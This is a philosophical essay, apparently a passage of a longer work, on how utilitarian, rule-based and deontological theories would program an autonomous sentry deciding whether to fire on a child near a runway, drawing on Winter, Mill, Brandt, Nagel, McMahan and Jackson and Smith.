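In the 2018 article *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Elliot Winter, a legal scholar at Newcastle, proposes using Bentham's method to program real autonomous weapons. Winter starts from the law's rule of proportionality, which compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with its military advantage, and considers this rule already utilitarian. Lawyers disagree about that, but the proposal is worth examining as a design whatever the law turns out to require.

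Winter assumed that machines would be unable to make such judgments for decades, so people would have to make them beforehand and turn them into values a machine could apply. Makers of driverless cars had already faced this problem, and in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager said the company's cars would save the person inside. Winter rejected this approach for weapons because a fixed preference for one side does not weigh gain against harm. German rules let manufacturers program driverless cars to reduce the number of injuries but not to consider age. The rules return control to the driver when the choice is between one life and another, but a sentry with a few seconds to act has no person who could take over.

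Programmers would first list every relevant gain and harm. Winter would include results by default, since leaving some out could distort the balance. Programmers would then decide how far ahead to look. Destroying a tank, for example, might save only the people it would have killed, or it might contribute to the success of a whole operation. Many states prefer to count the wider advantage. Winter accepts this only if they also count the wider harm, including long-term damage to civilians' physical and mental health. In the sentry case, a programmer who counted the later military benefits of saving the aircraft would also have to count the shooting's later effects on the child's family and neighbours.

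The next step is to measure military gain in the same units as harm, by counting lives saved and injuries prevented. In the aircrew case, this gives the threshold formula again. At a *p* of 0.16, firing saves an average of 1.45 lives for the crew of 20 and 0.58 for the crew of 8, and it kills the child in both cases.

Bentham's seven dimensions would serve as a template for finer comparisons. Winter asks how to compare the loss of one life with the prevention of a dozen serious injuries but does not give a figure. The Department of Transportation's fractions make the dozen injuries equal to 1.26 deaths, so they count for more than the one life. Policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would set the values before deployment, when they are calm and in no personal danger. States could publish the values, as they do some rules of engagement, or agree on them with other states. Winter hopes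 that they would also give more weight to harm. If they counted each civilian death as three, the thresholds for the two crews would be 0.83 and 0.33, and the sentry would hold fire in both cases. This would be humane, but like a preference for the crew, it would depart from strict utilitarian impartiality.

Setting the values in advance is the best part of the proposal. It lets people argue about a number before a machine uses it, whereas no one may ever learn how a frightened soldier weighed the lives. Winter's claim that technology has "finally caught up with Bentham" is less convincing, because the threshold formula is easy to work out by hand. Computers do the arithmetic much faster, but they don't supply the weights, and their estimate of *p* is only as good as the sensors and base rates allow.

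Winter also sets aside whether a person is a lawful target. That is reasonable in a short article about proportionality, but in the case of the child by the runway, most of the difficulty is deciding whether the child is one.

### The value of a statistical life

To show that people can put numbers on such things, Winter cites the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. In 2016 the Department of Transportation set it at $9.6 million. A later version of its guidance, *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

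The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If someone would pay $1,000 to reduce their annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. Most of the evidence in the 2016 guidance came from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The guidance warns that the method values reductions in risk rather than life itself, and that a constant value is unsuitable for much larger risks.

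This makes it a weak precedent for the sentry. The child's risk of death from a shot is 100%, and nobody has asked the child what payment would make that acceptable. Comparing lives with lives doesn't require a dollar value anyway, because pricing 1 death and 1.45 deaths at $14.2 million per death doesn't change the comparison.

Money matters only when the program compares lives with something else. Suppose the aircraft has no crew and costs $284 million, 20 times the official value of a statistical life. A program that used this value would treat losing the aircraft like losing a crew of 20, and to protect it would shoot a child who had an 84% chance of being harmless. Winter avoids this by measuring gain in lives saved, but then needs a way to decide how many lives an aircraft, a bridge or a radar station is worth.

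Winter's other example was the US Environmental Protection Agency, which stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the agency considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) notes that the agency said the change applies "for now". The decision covers only two pollutants and doesn't show that the method is impossible. Other officials still use it. The *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) from the FMCSA, the American regulator of lorries and buses, applies the same injury fractions as the 2016 guidance.

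### Whether the goods can be compared

Winter concedes that gain and harm seem as hard to compare as apples and oranges. Counting both in lives answers this objection for the aircrew case, but much of what armies fight for is difficult to convert into lives. Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and their colleagues gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians was acceptable. The published paper, *Unreliable protection* (2020), reports that both groups of experts "failed to reach reasonable judgment convergence". The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* adds that the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value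 into permitted deaths, but they could not.

Winter could answer that such wide disagreement among officers is a reason to set the values centrally. Civilians' safety already depends on which officer is on duty, and a published figure would at least be the same for everyone. That is a good argument for consistency, but the figure could still be wrong. An American committee and an Israeli one might choose very different numbers.

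A deeper objection is that there may be no correct number. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this view from Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this account, assigning weights to values and adding them up hides the conflict between them instead of resolving it. Schwarz observes that reducing human life to a single calculus was controversial even in Bentham's time, although the motive was partly egalitarian.

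Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives a more exact definition, in which two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Even a small improvement should settle a choice between equal options, so if the person choosing is still undecided, the options were not equal.

The test works well on the aircrew case. With a crew of 8 and a *p* of exactly 1/3.6, firing and holding fire have the same expected death toll. A ninth person aboard lowers the threshold to 0.25, and the utilitarian program fires. A human commander torn between the crew and the child might well stay torn after learning of the ninth person. Wang would say that the commander need not be confused or short of information, because the choice may be one that an extra life on one side doesn't settle.

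Under Wang's definition, incommensurability is a relation between particular options, so two goods can differ in kind and still be easy to compare in many cases. The comparison to apples and oranges is therefore misleading, since shoppers choose between them without difficulty. Similarly, shooting a harmless child to save a spare tyre is clearly wrong, even without a rate for converting lives into tyres. The objection applies to cases between these extremes, where the choice is hard. A program that reduces everything to one score cannot represent that difficulty, because it always scores one option higher or the two as exactly equal.

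An alternative is to keep the scores separate and discard only options that are worse in some respect and better in none. For the crew of 20, this eliminates firing when the 0.1 warning is available, since firing leads to more crew deaths and also kills the child. Without the warning, the method keeps both firing and holding fire, so the sentry has no instruction. Wang adds that the method would keep both options even when one is obviously better overall, as in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

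Asking people for the weights can also hide that they find some cases impossible to rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems with human values usually come from people who had to choose between two answers and could not call the answers incomparable. If a committee set Winter's values by voting on pairs of cases, it would get a complete set of weights even if half its members found the hardest pairs impossible to rank.

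The utilitarian's best reply is that the sentry has to do something. Holding fire exposes the crew to danger whether or not the options are incommensurable. A programmer could accept the objection and use a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose reasonable people count the child's death as anything from one to three times a crew member's. For the crew of 20, the threshold then lies between 0.11 and 0.33, and the *p* of 0.16 falls inside the range. The program would need a default for such cases. If the default is to hold fire, the sentry will behave exactly like one with a single threshold of 0.33.

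## What Mill's own theory would tell the programmer

A programmer told to use Mill's rule instead of Bentham's sum would have trouble knowing what to write. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill gives a single test of right and wrong but expects people to make most decisions by rules, so two quite different programs could be based on his theory. One would add up the expected deaths every time the alarm goes off. The other would follow rules that had worked well in the past, such as never firing on a child, without redoing the sum.

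### Higher and lower pleasures

Like Bentham, Mill holds that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain. But Mill thought it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when people consider quality in everything else. His test is to ask people who know two pleasures well which they prefer. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure, and the difference in quantity matters little. Mill expected them to choose the pleasures of intellect, feeling and imagination over those of mere sensation, which is why he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

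A program that gives everything a single score has trouble with this distinction, because enough of a lower pleasure will always make up for the loss of a higher one. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is bringing beer to the garrison. If every bottle has some small value, the program will shoot the child once the cargo is large enough. A program closer to Mill would compare the higher goods first and count the beer only to break a tie.

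When there are people on both sides, Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures changes very little, since every death ends pleasures of both kinds. Mill gives little support for using it to count an educated pilot for more than a child. He endorses Bentham's dictum that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, allowing only for the kind of happiness at stake, and the child stands to lose a whole adult life of higher pleasures.

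### Secondary principles

Critics complained that nobody has time to calculate the effects of an action before doing it. Mill replied that humanity has had its whole past to learn how actions such as murder and theft affect happiness. He called such lessons secondary principles and compared them to the Nautical Almanac, the published tables of the positions of the sun and stars, which sailors take to sea already calculated.

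The objection that there is no time to calculate utility before acting has no force against a computer, which can evaluate the threshold formula almost instantly. But the sentry lacks the experience behind the moral rules that Mill compared to a nautical almanac. People have thousands of years of evidence about killing one another, but almost none about machines that fire on children holding tubes.

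Two familiar principles apply at the runway: do not kill harmless people, and protect those who depend on you. They conflict because nobody knows whether the child is harmless. Mill thinks people need to go back to utility itself only when secondary principles conflict. But the programmer can foresee this conflict and settle it before the sentry is switched on.

Mill's discussion of lying suggests how to write an exception into a rule. He considers the rule against lying among the most useful people have, but he allows exceptions, such as withholding information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. He wanted people to acknowledge each exception openly and, if possible, define its limits, so that it would not extend to other cases. An exception to "do not fire on children" would therefore have to state what evidence the sentry needs and how many lives must be at risk,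 rather than simply allow it to fire "if necessary".

### The child's right

The best support for restraint comes in chapter 5, on justice. Mill writes that a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it. His only reason why society ought to do so is general utility, but he has a special kind of utility in mind, which is security. He considers it the most vital of all interests, because nothing beyond the present moment is worth much to someone who could lose everything in the next. The rules against hurting people are therefore stricter than any others, since a person may manage without other people's help but always needs them not to do harm.

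A harmless child by the runway has a right of this sort, and a small gain in expected lives seems too little to override it. For the crew of 20 and a *p* of 0.16, the gain from firing is 0.45 of a life. Mill accepts that another social duty can occasionally overrule a maxim of justice. To save a life, he says, one may steal food or medicine, or kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to work. But the victims in these examples lose only property or liberty. Mill does not say how many lives would justify killing someone harmless.

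If society owes people protection from attack, it owes the crew protection too. Mill puts wrongful aggression among the clearest cases of injustice, so an attacking child might lose the right not to be shot. But he also lists the maxim that people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily, which would matter if an adult had ordered the child to fire. When maxims of justice conflict like this, he thinks only utility can decide. The programmer then has to calculate utility again, this time including the security of everyone who lives near a machine that shoots people who are probably harmless.

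### Act or rule utilitarian?

Mill's statement that actions are right as they tend to promote happiness sounds like a test of each act. Elsewhere he seems to test rules instead. He says people should refrain from some acts, even though the results might be good in a particular case, because the acts belong to a class which, "if practised generally, would be generally injurious".

In 1953 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that critics had misread Mill as an act utilitarian when he was a kind of rule utilitarian. Three years later the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart attacked rule utilitarianism in general. He thought rules were shortcuts for people who were short of time or likely to be biased. Someone who had reliably worked out that breaking a rule would do more good had no reason to keep it, just as a navigator has no reason to steer by a known misprint in the almanac. Smart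 called keeping the rule in such a case "rule worship".

Later scholars have not settled the matter. Those who favour the act reading, such as Roger Crisp, can cite an 1872 letter to the logician John Venn, in which Mill wrote that an action should be tested by its own consequences, not by what would happen if everyone did the same. He added, though, that considering what would happen if everyone did the same is usually the only way to work out the action's own consequences. David Lyons instead stressed a passage in chapter 5, where Mill says that people call an act wrong only if they think someone ought to be punished for it, by law, by public opinion or by conscience. On this reading, an act is wrong if society would be justified in enforcing a rule against it, not simply because it falls short of the best outcome.

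A programmer can avoid much of this dispute by separating the standard for what makes an act right from the method for choosing acts. Barnes, a US Army officer, traces this distinction to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* and applies it to soldiers. Barnes describes a commander who wants the best overall outcome and therefore commits to the rules of war, firmly enough to keep them even when breaking one would do somewhat more good. In one example, the commander refuses to torture a captive who knows where a bomb is buried in a schoolyard, even though four soldiers and ten children will die if the captive does not talk.

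Barnes lets the commander set a rule aside in extreme circumstances, and contrasts the schoolyard with a nuclear bomb that would kill a million people in Denver. Barnes admits that there is no easy way for the commander to recognize an extreme case. An officer can leave the question open until a case arises, but a programmer has to enter a figure beforehand, somewhere in the wide range between 14 and a million.

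### From one alarm to a thousand

A program makes the same choice whenever it gets the same inputs, so writing one means choosing a policy. Suppose sentries of this type raise 1,000 alarms at a *p* of 0.16, each while an aircraft with a crew of 20 is landing. About 161 of the children are attackers and 839 are not. The table compares two simple policies with the second sensor check described earlier, assuming the check finishes before any launch.

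| Policy | Crew killed | Attackers killed | Harmless children killed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold fire | 1,610 | 0 | 0 | 1,610 |
| Always fire | 161 | 161 | 839 | 1,161 |
| Fire only if a second sensor agrees | 233 | 153 | 42 | 428 |

Always firing saves about 450 more lives on balance than always holding, but it kills about 840 children who threatened no one. All of the benefit comes from the other 161 shots.

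Checking first is much better than either of the first two policies, and a rule utilitarian would adopt it wherever there is time. When there is no time to check, the rule utilitarian has to compare those two policies, which is harder.

### What changes when people know the policy

Multiplying one case by 1,000 doesn't change which option comes out ahead. The result can change because enemies, neighbours, crews and other armies learn how the sentry behaves and respond. To reverse the result, their responses would have to make firing about 450 deaths worse relative to holding.

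An enemy who wanted pictures of dead children could use harmless children as decoys by sending them to the runway with drainpipes. Each decoy the sentry flagged would die under the firing policy but not under the holding policy. About 450 such deaths, or fewer than three for each real attacker, would cancel the firing policy's whole benefit.

But a sentry that never shoots children also gives the enemy a reason to use them to carry and fire missiles. Each extra attack on a crew of 20 kills 10 people on average, so 45 extra attacks would double the advantage of firing. A child taking a missile to an adult counts as harmless in the table, because the child is not about to attack. Yet if more than one delivery in ten led to an attack, and shooting the child would stop the delivery, killing couriers would also save more lives than it took, on average.

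The effect of killing 1,000 children on the local population could easily cancel the firing policy's advantage. That would take 45 later deaths for every 100 shootings, slightly fewer than the half a death per shooting assumed earlier for Afghanistan. But fear could also reduce the number of deaths. If parents who had heard about the sentry kept half of the 839 harmless children at home, the policy would kill about 420 fewer people.

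Crews might lose trust in the machine under either policy. Some would refuse to land if it never fired on children. If it did fire on them, others might switch it off after seeing whom it had killed. Switching it off at half of the landings would reduce the 450 lives saved to about 225 and leave those landings open to adult attackers. If the sentry recognizes adult attackers reliably and each one it shoots saves a net 8 lives (9 crew members less the attacker), missing 28 of them would offset the remaining gain of about 225 lives.

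Imitation may be the easiest effect to overlook. Another army could copy the firing policy with a poorer detector or in a place where hostile children are rarer. If *p* were only 0.05 for that army's alarms, 1,000 of them would lead to 1,050 deaths under the firing policy and 500 under the holding policy. The extra deaths from about 820 such alarms would equal the number of lives the original policy had saved.

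Together, a hundred extra decoys, 200 revenge killings and 275 alarms in the imitating army would also be enough to erase the 450-life advantage, if nothing offset them. Nobody has measured these quantities for armed sentries, so the figures can't show that holding fire is the better policy, but they do show that the advantage is fragile. A programmer who leaves these responses out is in effect assuming that they cancel each other out.

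### Brandt and Hare on the rules of war

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, opened a discussion of the rules of war in an issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* by defending limits on killing that do not depend on results. In the same issue, Brandt (1972), in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, agreed that some acts are out of bounds, but on the utilitarian ground that certain rules do the most good over the long run if armies accept and enforce them. In his view, utility determines which rules to adopt, and those rules then bind absolutely, whatever an officer expects to gain by breaking one.

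Brandt explained the practical side in a talk on tactical nuclear weapons at the West Point military academy, which Rains and McRee (1980) printed in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium*. He argued that commanders can hardly be expected to know decision theory and are unlikely to weigh options carefully during combat, so "the officer must go by a book". Philosophers could not write the book alone, because they don't know which situations arise in war. Brandt's example was an Army rule against using an atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He liked that officers could apply the rule from printed tables without speculating, though he did not endorse the 5% figure. He also insisted that all lives count alike, including those of enemy soldiers.

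One reason Brandt gave for thinking a book written this way would be morally right was that nations would choose such rules if they expected to fight a war some day but did not know whether they would be the stronger side. We can apply the same test to the 1,000 alarms, which involve 20,000 crew members and 1,000 children. Someone who did not know which of these people they would be would have a 5.5% chance of dying if the sentry always fired and a 7.7% chance if it always held fire, which favours firing. But every flagged child dies if the sentry always fires, while nobody's risk is much above 8% if it always holds fire. A cautious person might well choose holding fire, to avoid the chance of being a child who is certain to die.

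Brandt acknowledged that John Rawls, the American philosopher who developed this approach most fully, had not reached a utilitarian conclusion. The blog post *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008) objects that impartial, rational people could accept many sets of rules that contradict one another, so their acceptance cannot determine which set is right. The runway figures support the objection, since both choosers are impartial and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

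Hare (1972) argued in *Rules of war and moral reasoning* that five moral theories are equivalent in practice, because all of them require impartial attention to consequences and principles that apply universally. Hare also distinguished general principles, which are taught because they form good character, from more specific ones, which help with particular cases and with conflicts between the general principles. An army could load the general principles into the sentry and leave the specific reasoning to the people who write and revise its program. However, the argument from character applies mainly to those people, since the sentry lacks the fear and anger that soldiers need firm habits to withstand.

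### Does the rule collapse into the sum?

A standard objection is that rule utilitarianism becomes act utilitarianism once its rules are good enough. Take the rule "never fire on a child after a single alarm". With a crew of 8, about 640 people die per 1,000 alarms under this rule, against 1,060 if the sentry always fires. With a crew of 20, the rule does worse than always firing. An exception for large crews would therefore improve it, and so would exceptions for aircraft with flares and for stronger evidence. After enough improvements, the sentry fires whenever *p* × *n* × *q* × *s* is greater than 1, which is the act utilitarian formula. Lyons gave a general version of this argument in 1965.

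Defenders of rules usually answer that people could not learn such a complicated rule and would abuse its exceptions. This answer works for Brandt's officer, who needs a rulebook short enough to learn, but less well for a computer, which can remember and apply a thousand exceptions.

Still, a machine has an advantage if the best rule is simple. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that people administer rules badly because they are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. Robots could apply the same rules without these failings. A human sentry with friends on the aircraft might look for an excuse to break a rule against firing on children, but a robot would not. The robot would follow a bad rule just as consistently, and would shoot all 839 harmless children if the rule required it. MacIntosh accepts that understanding law includes knowing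 when to break it, and that this might require a robot that can deliberate as a person does.

The collapse is also less complete than it looks, because the formula covers only the results of a single shot and leaves out how enemies respond to the program. At a *p* of 0.16, the sentry would fire to protect crews of 14 or more, and an enemy who worked this out could send children against aircraft with smaller crews. A rule with many exceptions would also be hard for parents and crews to predict and for inspectors to check.

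An act utilitarian can count all of this, since installing a program is an act and its consequences include what the sentry does at every later alarm. If a simple rule would have the best results overall, an act utilitarian programmer should install it. The sentry would then hold fire even when shooting scored better on the formula, and unlike Barnes's commander, it could not decide that this was the extreme case.

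## How duty-based constraints change the decision

A rule utilitarian who forbids the sentry to shoot children does so because the rule seems to save lives, and would drop it if better figures showed that it didn't. A deontologist might write the same rule because a harmless child has a right not to be killed, a reason that doesn't depend on the figures.

A deontological constraint changes the order in which the program works. A utilitarian program compares the expected deaths from every action. A constrained program first checks whether it may shoot this child at all. If it may not, it rules out firing before it counts any crew lives. It can still compare expected deaths to choose among the remaining actions, such as holding fire and warning the aircraft.

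The program with the constraint could sometimes fire when the utilitarian program would not. The utilitarian program would never shoot to protect a crew of 2, even if it were certain that the target was an attacker. Most deontologists think that someone who sets out to murder another person is liable to be killed in that person's defence, so their program could shoot a willing attacker to protect a single pilot.

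### Why the shot might be worse than losing the crew

Deontologists have to explain why the sentry should ever hold fire when doing so will probably lead to more deaths. One explanation comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which forbids treating people merely as means. The word "merely" leaves room for using someone who has agreed to it, as a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home. But in the trolley problem, whoever pushes the man off the footbridge uses his body to stop the trolley without his agreement.

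A mistaken shot at the runway probably doesn't use the child in this way. The crew would be just as safe if the child with the drainpipe had stayed at home, whereas the plan on the footbridge needs the man to be there. But Kant's ban applies to one benefit a utilitarian would count in favour of always firing, which is that frightened parents would keep other children away from the runway. An army that shot harmless children to create that fear would be using them as a warning to others.

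The distinction between doing harm and allowing it fits the case better. If the sentry fires, it kills the child. If it holds fire and the missile hits, the attacker kills the crew, and the sentry has failed to prevent it. According to Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*, one of deontology's basic commitments is that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. This is why most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five others. But the army put the sentry there to protect the crew, who may have flown without an escort because of it. Letting them die is therefore worse than failing to rescue strangers, though it still isn't the same as killing them.

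Nagel calls the strict form of this view absolutism. Absolutists try to do good and prevent harm, but not through certain acts, including murder, which Nagel defines as the deliberate killing of the harmless. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), a blog post, sets out the standard challenge. Five people are each about to murder someone, and a sixth murder would prevent all five. If murder is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid one that would prevent five. Nagel answers that absolutism requires people to avoid committing murder whatever the consequences, not to prevent murder by any means necessary. A theory that only ranked murder as the worst possible event would allow one murder to prevent several, so it would not prohibit murder absolutely.

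Nagel argues that the prohibition on murder can't be explained by a wish to stay morally pure, though it can look that way when obeying it means other people die. Murder can compromise the murderer's purity only if something is already wrong with it.

Nagel suggests instead that hostile treatment of a person must respond to something about that person. Someone who machine-guns a soldier throwing grenades is responding to the danger the soldier poses, but someone who machine-guns the soldier's wife and children to distract him is not responding to anything about them. Nagel tentatively connects this with what one could say to the victim. The sentry's programmer could tell a child who really was attacking, "You were about to shoot down the aircraft." An honest explanation to a harmless child shot at a *p* of 0.16 would be that about one in six children who set off the alarm is an attacker,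 which is a fact about other children. A utilitarian could answer that a reasonable victim would accept the figures, and Nagel admits that his suggestion needs much more development.

### A harmless child, a forced child and a willing one

The child with the drainpipe is the simplest case, since shooting this child breaks the constraint and protects nobody. Nagel takes "innocent" to mean "currently harmless", so innocence in his sense depends little on guilt. Soldiers may not shoot a wicked hairdresser who supports the enemy government, on his view, but they may shoot a decent conscript driving a tank at them with deep regret. By this test, a child about to fire a missile is not innocent, regardless of what adults did to bring the child there.

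McMahan rejects the test in *Child Soldiers* (2010), pointing out that someone who fights back against a murderer also endangers the murderer, yet surely keeps her own right to life. So a threat must at least be unjust to make the person who poses it liable. This complicates the aircrew case, which doesn't specify whose war is just. If the aircraft is bringing troops to an unjust invasion and the child is resisting it, then under McMahan's theory the sentry has no justification for shooting the child.

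McMahan also thinks that liability requires responsibility. Suppose a villain drugs a man so that he loses all control of himself and sets out to kill a stranger. The stranger can save herself by killing either of them. Nearly everyone would say she should kill the villain, even though the drugged man is attacking her. McMahan concludes that the villain is liable and the drugged man is not, because a person with no control over his actions cannot violate someone's rights, just as a falling rock or a charging tiger cannot.

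A child with a missile may be in much the same position as the drugged man. McMahan describes how armed men force an 8-year-old boy to kill his best friend in front of his village, then abduct, brutalise and indoctrinate him. When he is 11 or 12, they give him a gun and drugs that dull his conscience and fear. If he cannot resist the order to fight, he is what McMahan calls a nonresponsible threat, and he keeps his right not to be killed.

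Not every child soldier is like this. A 17-year-old volunteer differs very little from a 19-year-old soldier, and parents hold even young children partly responsible for tormenting a cat. McMahan therefore thinks it most reasonable to treat child soldiers in general as less responsible than adults, and so less liable. Sutherland (2023), in *The Spectrum of Liability to Defensive Harm*, also considers them partly responsible and notes that former child soldiers often express guilt about what they did.

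Partial liability affects how much harm a defender may do and how much risk the defender should accept to avoid it. Against a partially liable attacker, the sentry might have to shoot to wound, or give a warning that leaves the crew in somewhat more danger, where it would be allowed to kill an adult volunteer. McMahan suggests that mercy may explain why people feel they should show such restraint, while Sutherland argues that justice requires it. This matters to a programmer because an army may treat mercy as optional, but the program must include whatever justice requires.

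### Defending the crew against a blameless child

Many people think it permissible to kill even a blameless threat. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a villain who pushes a man off a cliff above the deck where you are lying with your leg in traction. The falling man will crush you unless you impale him on your sun umbrella, and most people believe that you may do so.

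McMahan shares the common intuition that people may kill nonresponsible threats in self-defence, but has come to think that nothing justifies it. Nobody may kill an innocent bystander to save their own life. The falling man differs from a bystander only in his position in the chain of causes, which he did not choose. McMahan argues that if the bystander has a right not to be killed, so does the falling man.

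Critics reply that killing the falling man differs from using a bystander as a shield. You would be no worse off if the falling man had never existed, so killing him only removes a danger. Someone who uses a shield benefits from the bystander's presence. Kant's ban on using people merely as means therefore covers the shield much more clearly than the falling man. A hostile child at the runway resembles the falling man, because killing the child would also only remove a danger. The difference seems real, but it is less clear that it is large enough to justify killing a child who has done nothing voluntarily.

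Even if McMahan is right about liability, the sentry need not always let the crew die. McMahan accepts that averting a disaster might justify killing an innocent person, although the killing would still wrong that person. This lesser-evil justification is usually unavailable when one life is at stake on each side. McMahan (2018) denies that people may kill a nonresponsible threat to save themselves or one other person, except perhaps when the threat would soon die anyway.

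If the child is certainly attacking, the shot saves an average of 3.6 lives on an aircraft with a crew of 8 and 9 lives on one with a crew of 20. Whether that justifies the shot depends on the dispute about the falling man. If a blameless attacker has the same protection as a bystander, and it is wrong to push one man off the footbridge to save five, then 3.6 lives are too few and 9 may be as well. Someone who thinks removing a threat is easier to justify than using a bystander could permit the shot for either crew. The sentry cannot appeal to self-preference, as you might under the cliff, because its own life is not at stake.

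McMahan's account also makes it hard to say how much responsibility makes a person liable to be killed. Lazar (2010) argues in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* that if a little is enough, many civilians who contribute to an unjust war are liable too. If a lot is required, many frightened or misinformed adult soldiers are not liable, and even an army with a just cause could hardly fight.

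A further problem for a machine is that *p* is the probability that the child is about to attack, whereas McMahan's theory requires the probability that the child is attacking and is responsible for it. If *p* is 0.95 but only half of the child attackers in the area are responsible enough to be liable, the second probability is 0.475. A camera cannot detect facts that affect responsibility, such as whether somebody threatened the child's parents that morning. The calculations below use the more permissive view that the sentry may shoot any hostile child to defend the crew, so only *p* matters.

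### Requiring a probability of 0.9

A constraint against killing harmless people cannot require certainty that the target is hostile, or the sentry could never fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes, even driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. The obvious solution is to set a minimum probability that the target is hostile, say 0.9.

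After a single alarm, *p* is 0.16, so the sentry holds fire whether the crew is 8 or 20. If the aircraft carried 1,000 people, holding fire would lead to about 81 expected deaths and firing to about 9. The sentry would still hold fire, because the number of people aboard is not part of the test.

Better evidence can change the decision. A second independent alarm raises *p* to 0.78, which is still too low, but a third raises it to 0.99, which is high enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms with a crew of 20 aboard each time, requiring three sensors to agree instead of two reduces the number of harmless children the sentry kills from 42 to about 2. It also raises the number of crew deaths from 233 to about 302, assuming the checks finish before any launch. Counting the attackers too, the third check results in about 21 more deaths overall, so an act utilitarian would stop at two. A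 deontologist could accept 69 more crew deaths to avoid killing 40 harmless children.

A stricter figure than 0.9 might be even fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians accept the risk from cars partly because they also ride in them, but a child who lives near the runway bears the risk from the sentry without benefiting from it.

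It is hard to explain why the figure should be 0.9 rather than 0.89 or 0.95. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a minimum from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

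Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If the probability of having promised is 0.5, painting has a 0.5 chance of keeping a promise, which is the best result, and going to the game has no chance of it. Each option has a 0.5 chance of a result at least as good as enjoying the game with no promise broken. Only going to the game can break a promise. Painting therefore dominates when the probability of having promised is 0.5 or higher, but not when it is 0.49.

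If we replace breaking a promise with killing a harmless child in this argument, the sentry may not fire unless *p* is above 0.5. Tarsney treats 0.5 as a lower bound and admits that it seems lax for serious duties, since a judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The argument also assumes that the safer option breaks no duty, but an army that has promised to protect the crew may not have such an option.

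### Three permitted shots

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, raises a different problem for required probabilities. In its example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate murderer but absolutely forbids killing someone who is unaware of the danger, and the marksman doesn't know which each skier is. If the evidence against each skier is just strong enough to permit a shot, the theory can permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both, because the chance that both skiers are murderers is too low.

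The same thing can happen at the airfield. Suppose three aircraft are approaching three runways, and a child with a tube is standing beside each. The sentry gives each child a *p* of 0.95, and the probabilities are independent. Every shot passes the 0.9 test. The chance that all three children are hostile is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

This fails the test. (Two shots would just pass, at 0.9025.)

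If the rule is applied to each shot separately, it would allow the sentry to kill all three children with three bullets but not with one shell, because firing the shell is a single act with a 14% chance of killing at least one harmless child.

Applying the test to everything the sentry does is no better. After two shots, the third crew would lose its protection, even though the evidence about the third child is just as strong. To keep a 0.9 chance of never hitting a harmless child over 100 shots, the sentry would need a *p* of about 0.999 for each shot. But a sentry that fires 100 shots at a *p* of 0.95 has a 99.4% chance of killing at least one harmless child.

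Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the test should apply to each possible victim separately, because the constraint protects individuals from what they are entitled to object to. A child with a 5% chance of being harmless does not have a stronger complaint just because the sentry also shoots two others. Under this test, the three bullets and the shell are both permissible. Testing each victim separately fits the idea of a right not to be killed better than limiting the sentry's total risk does.

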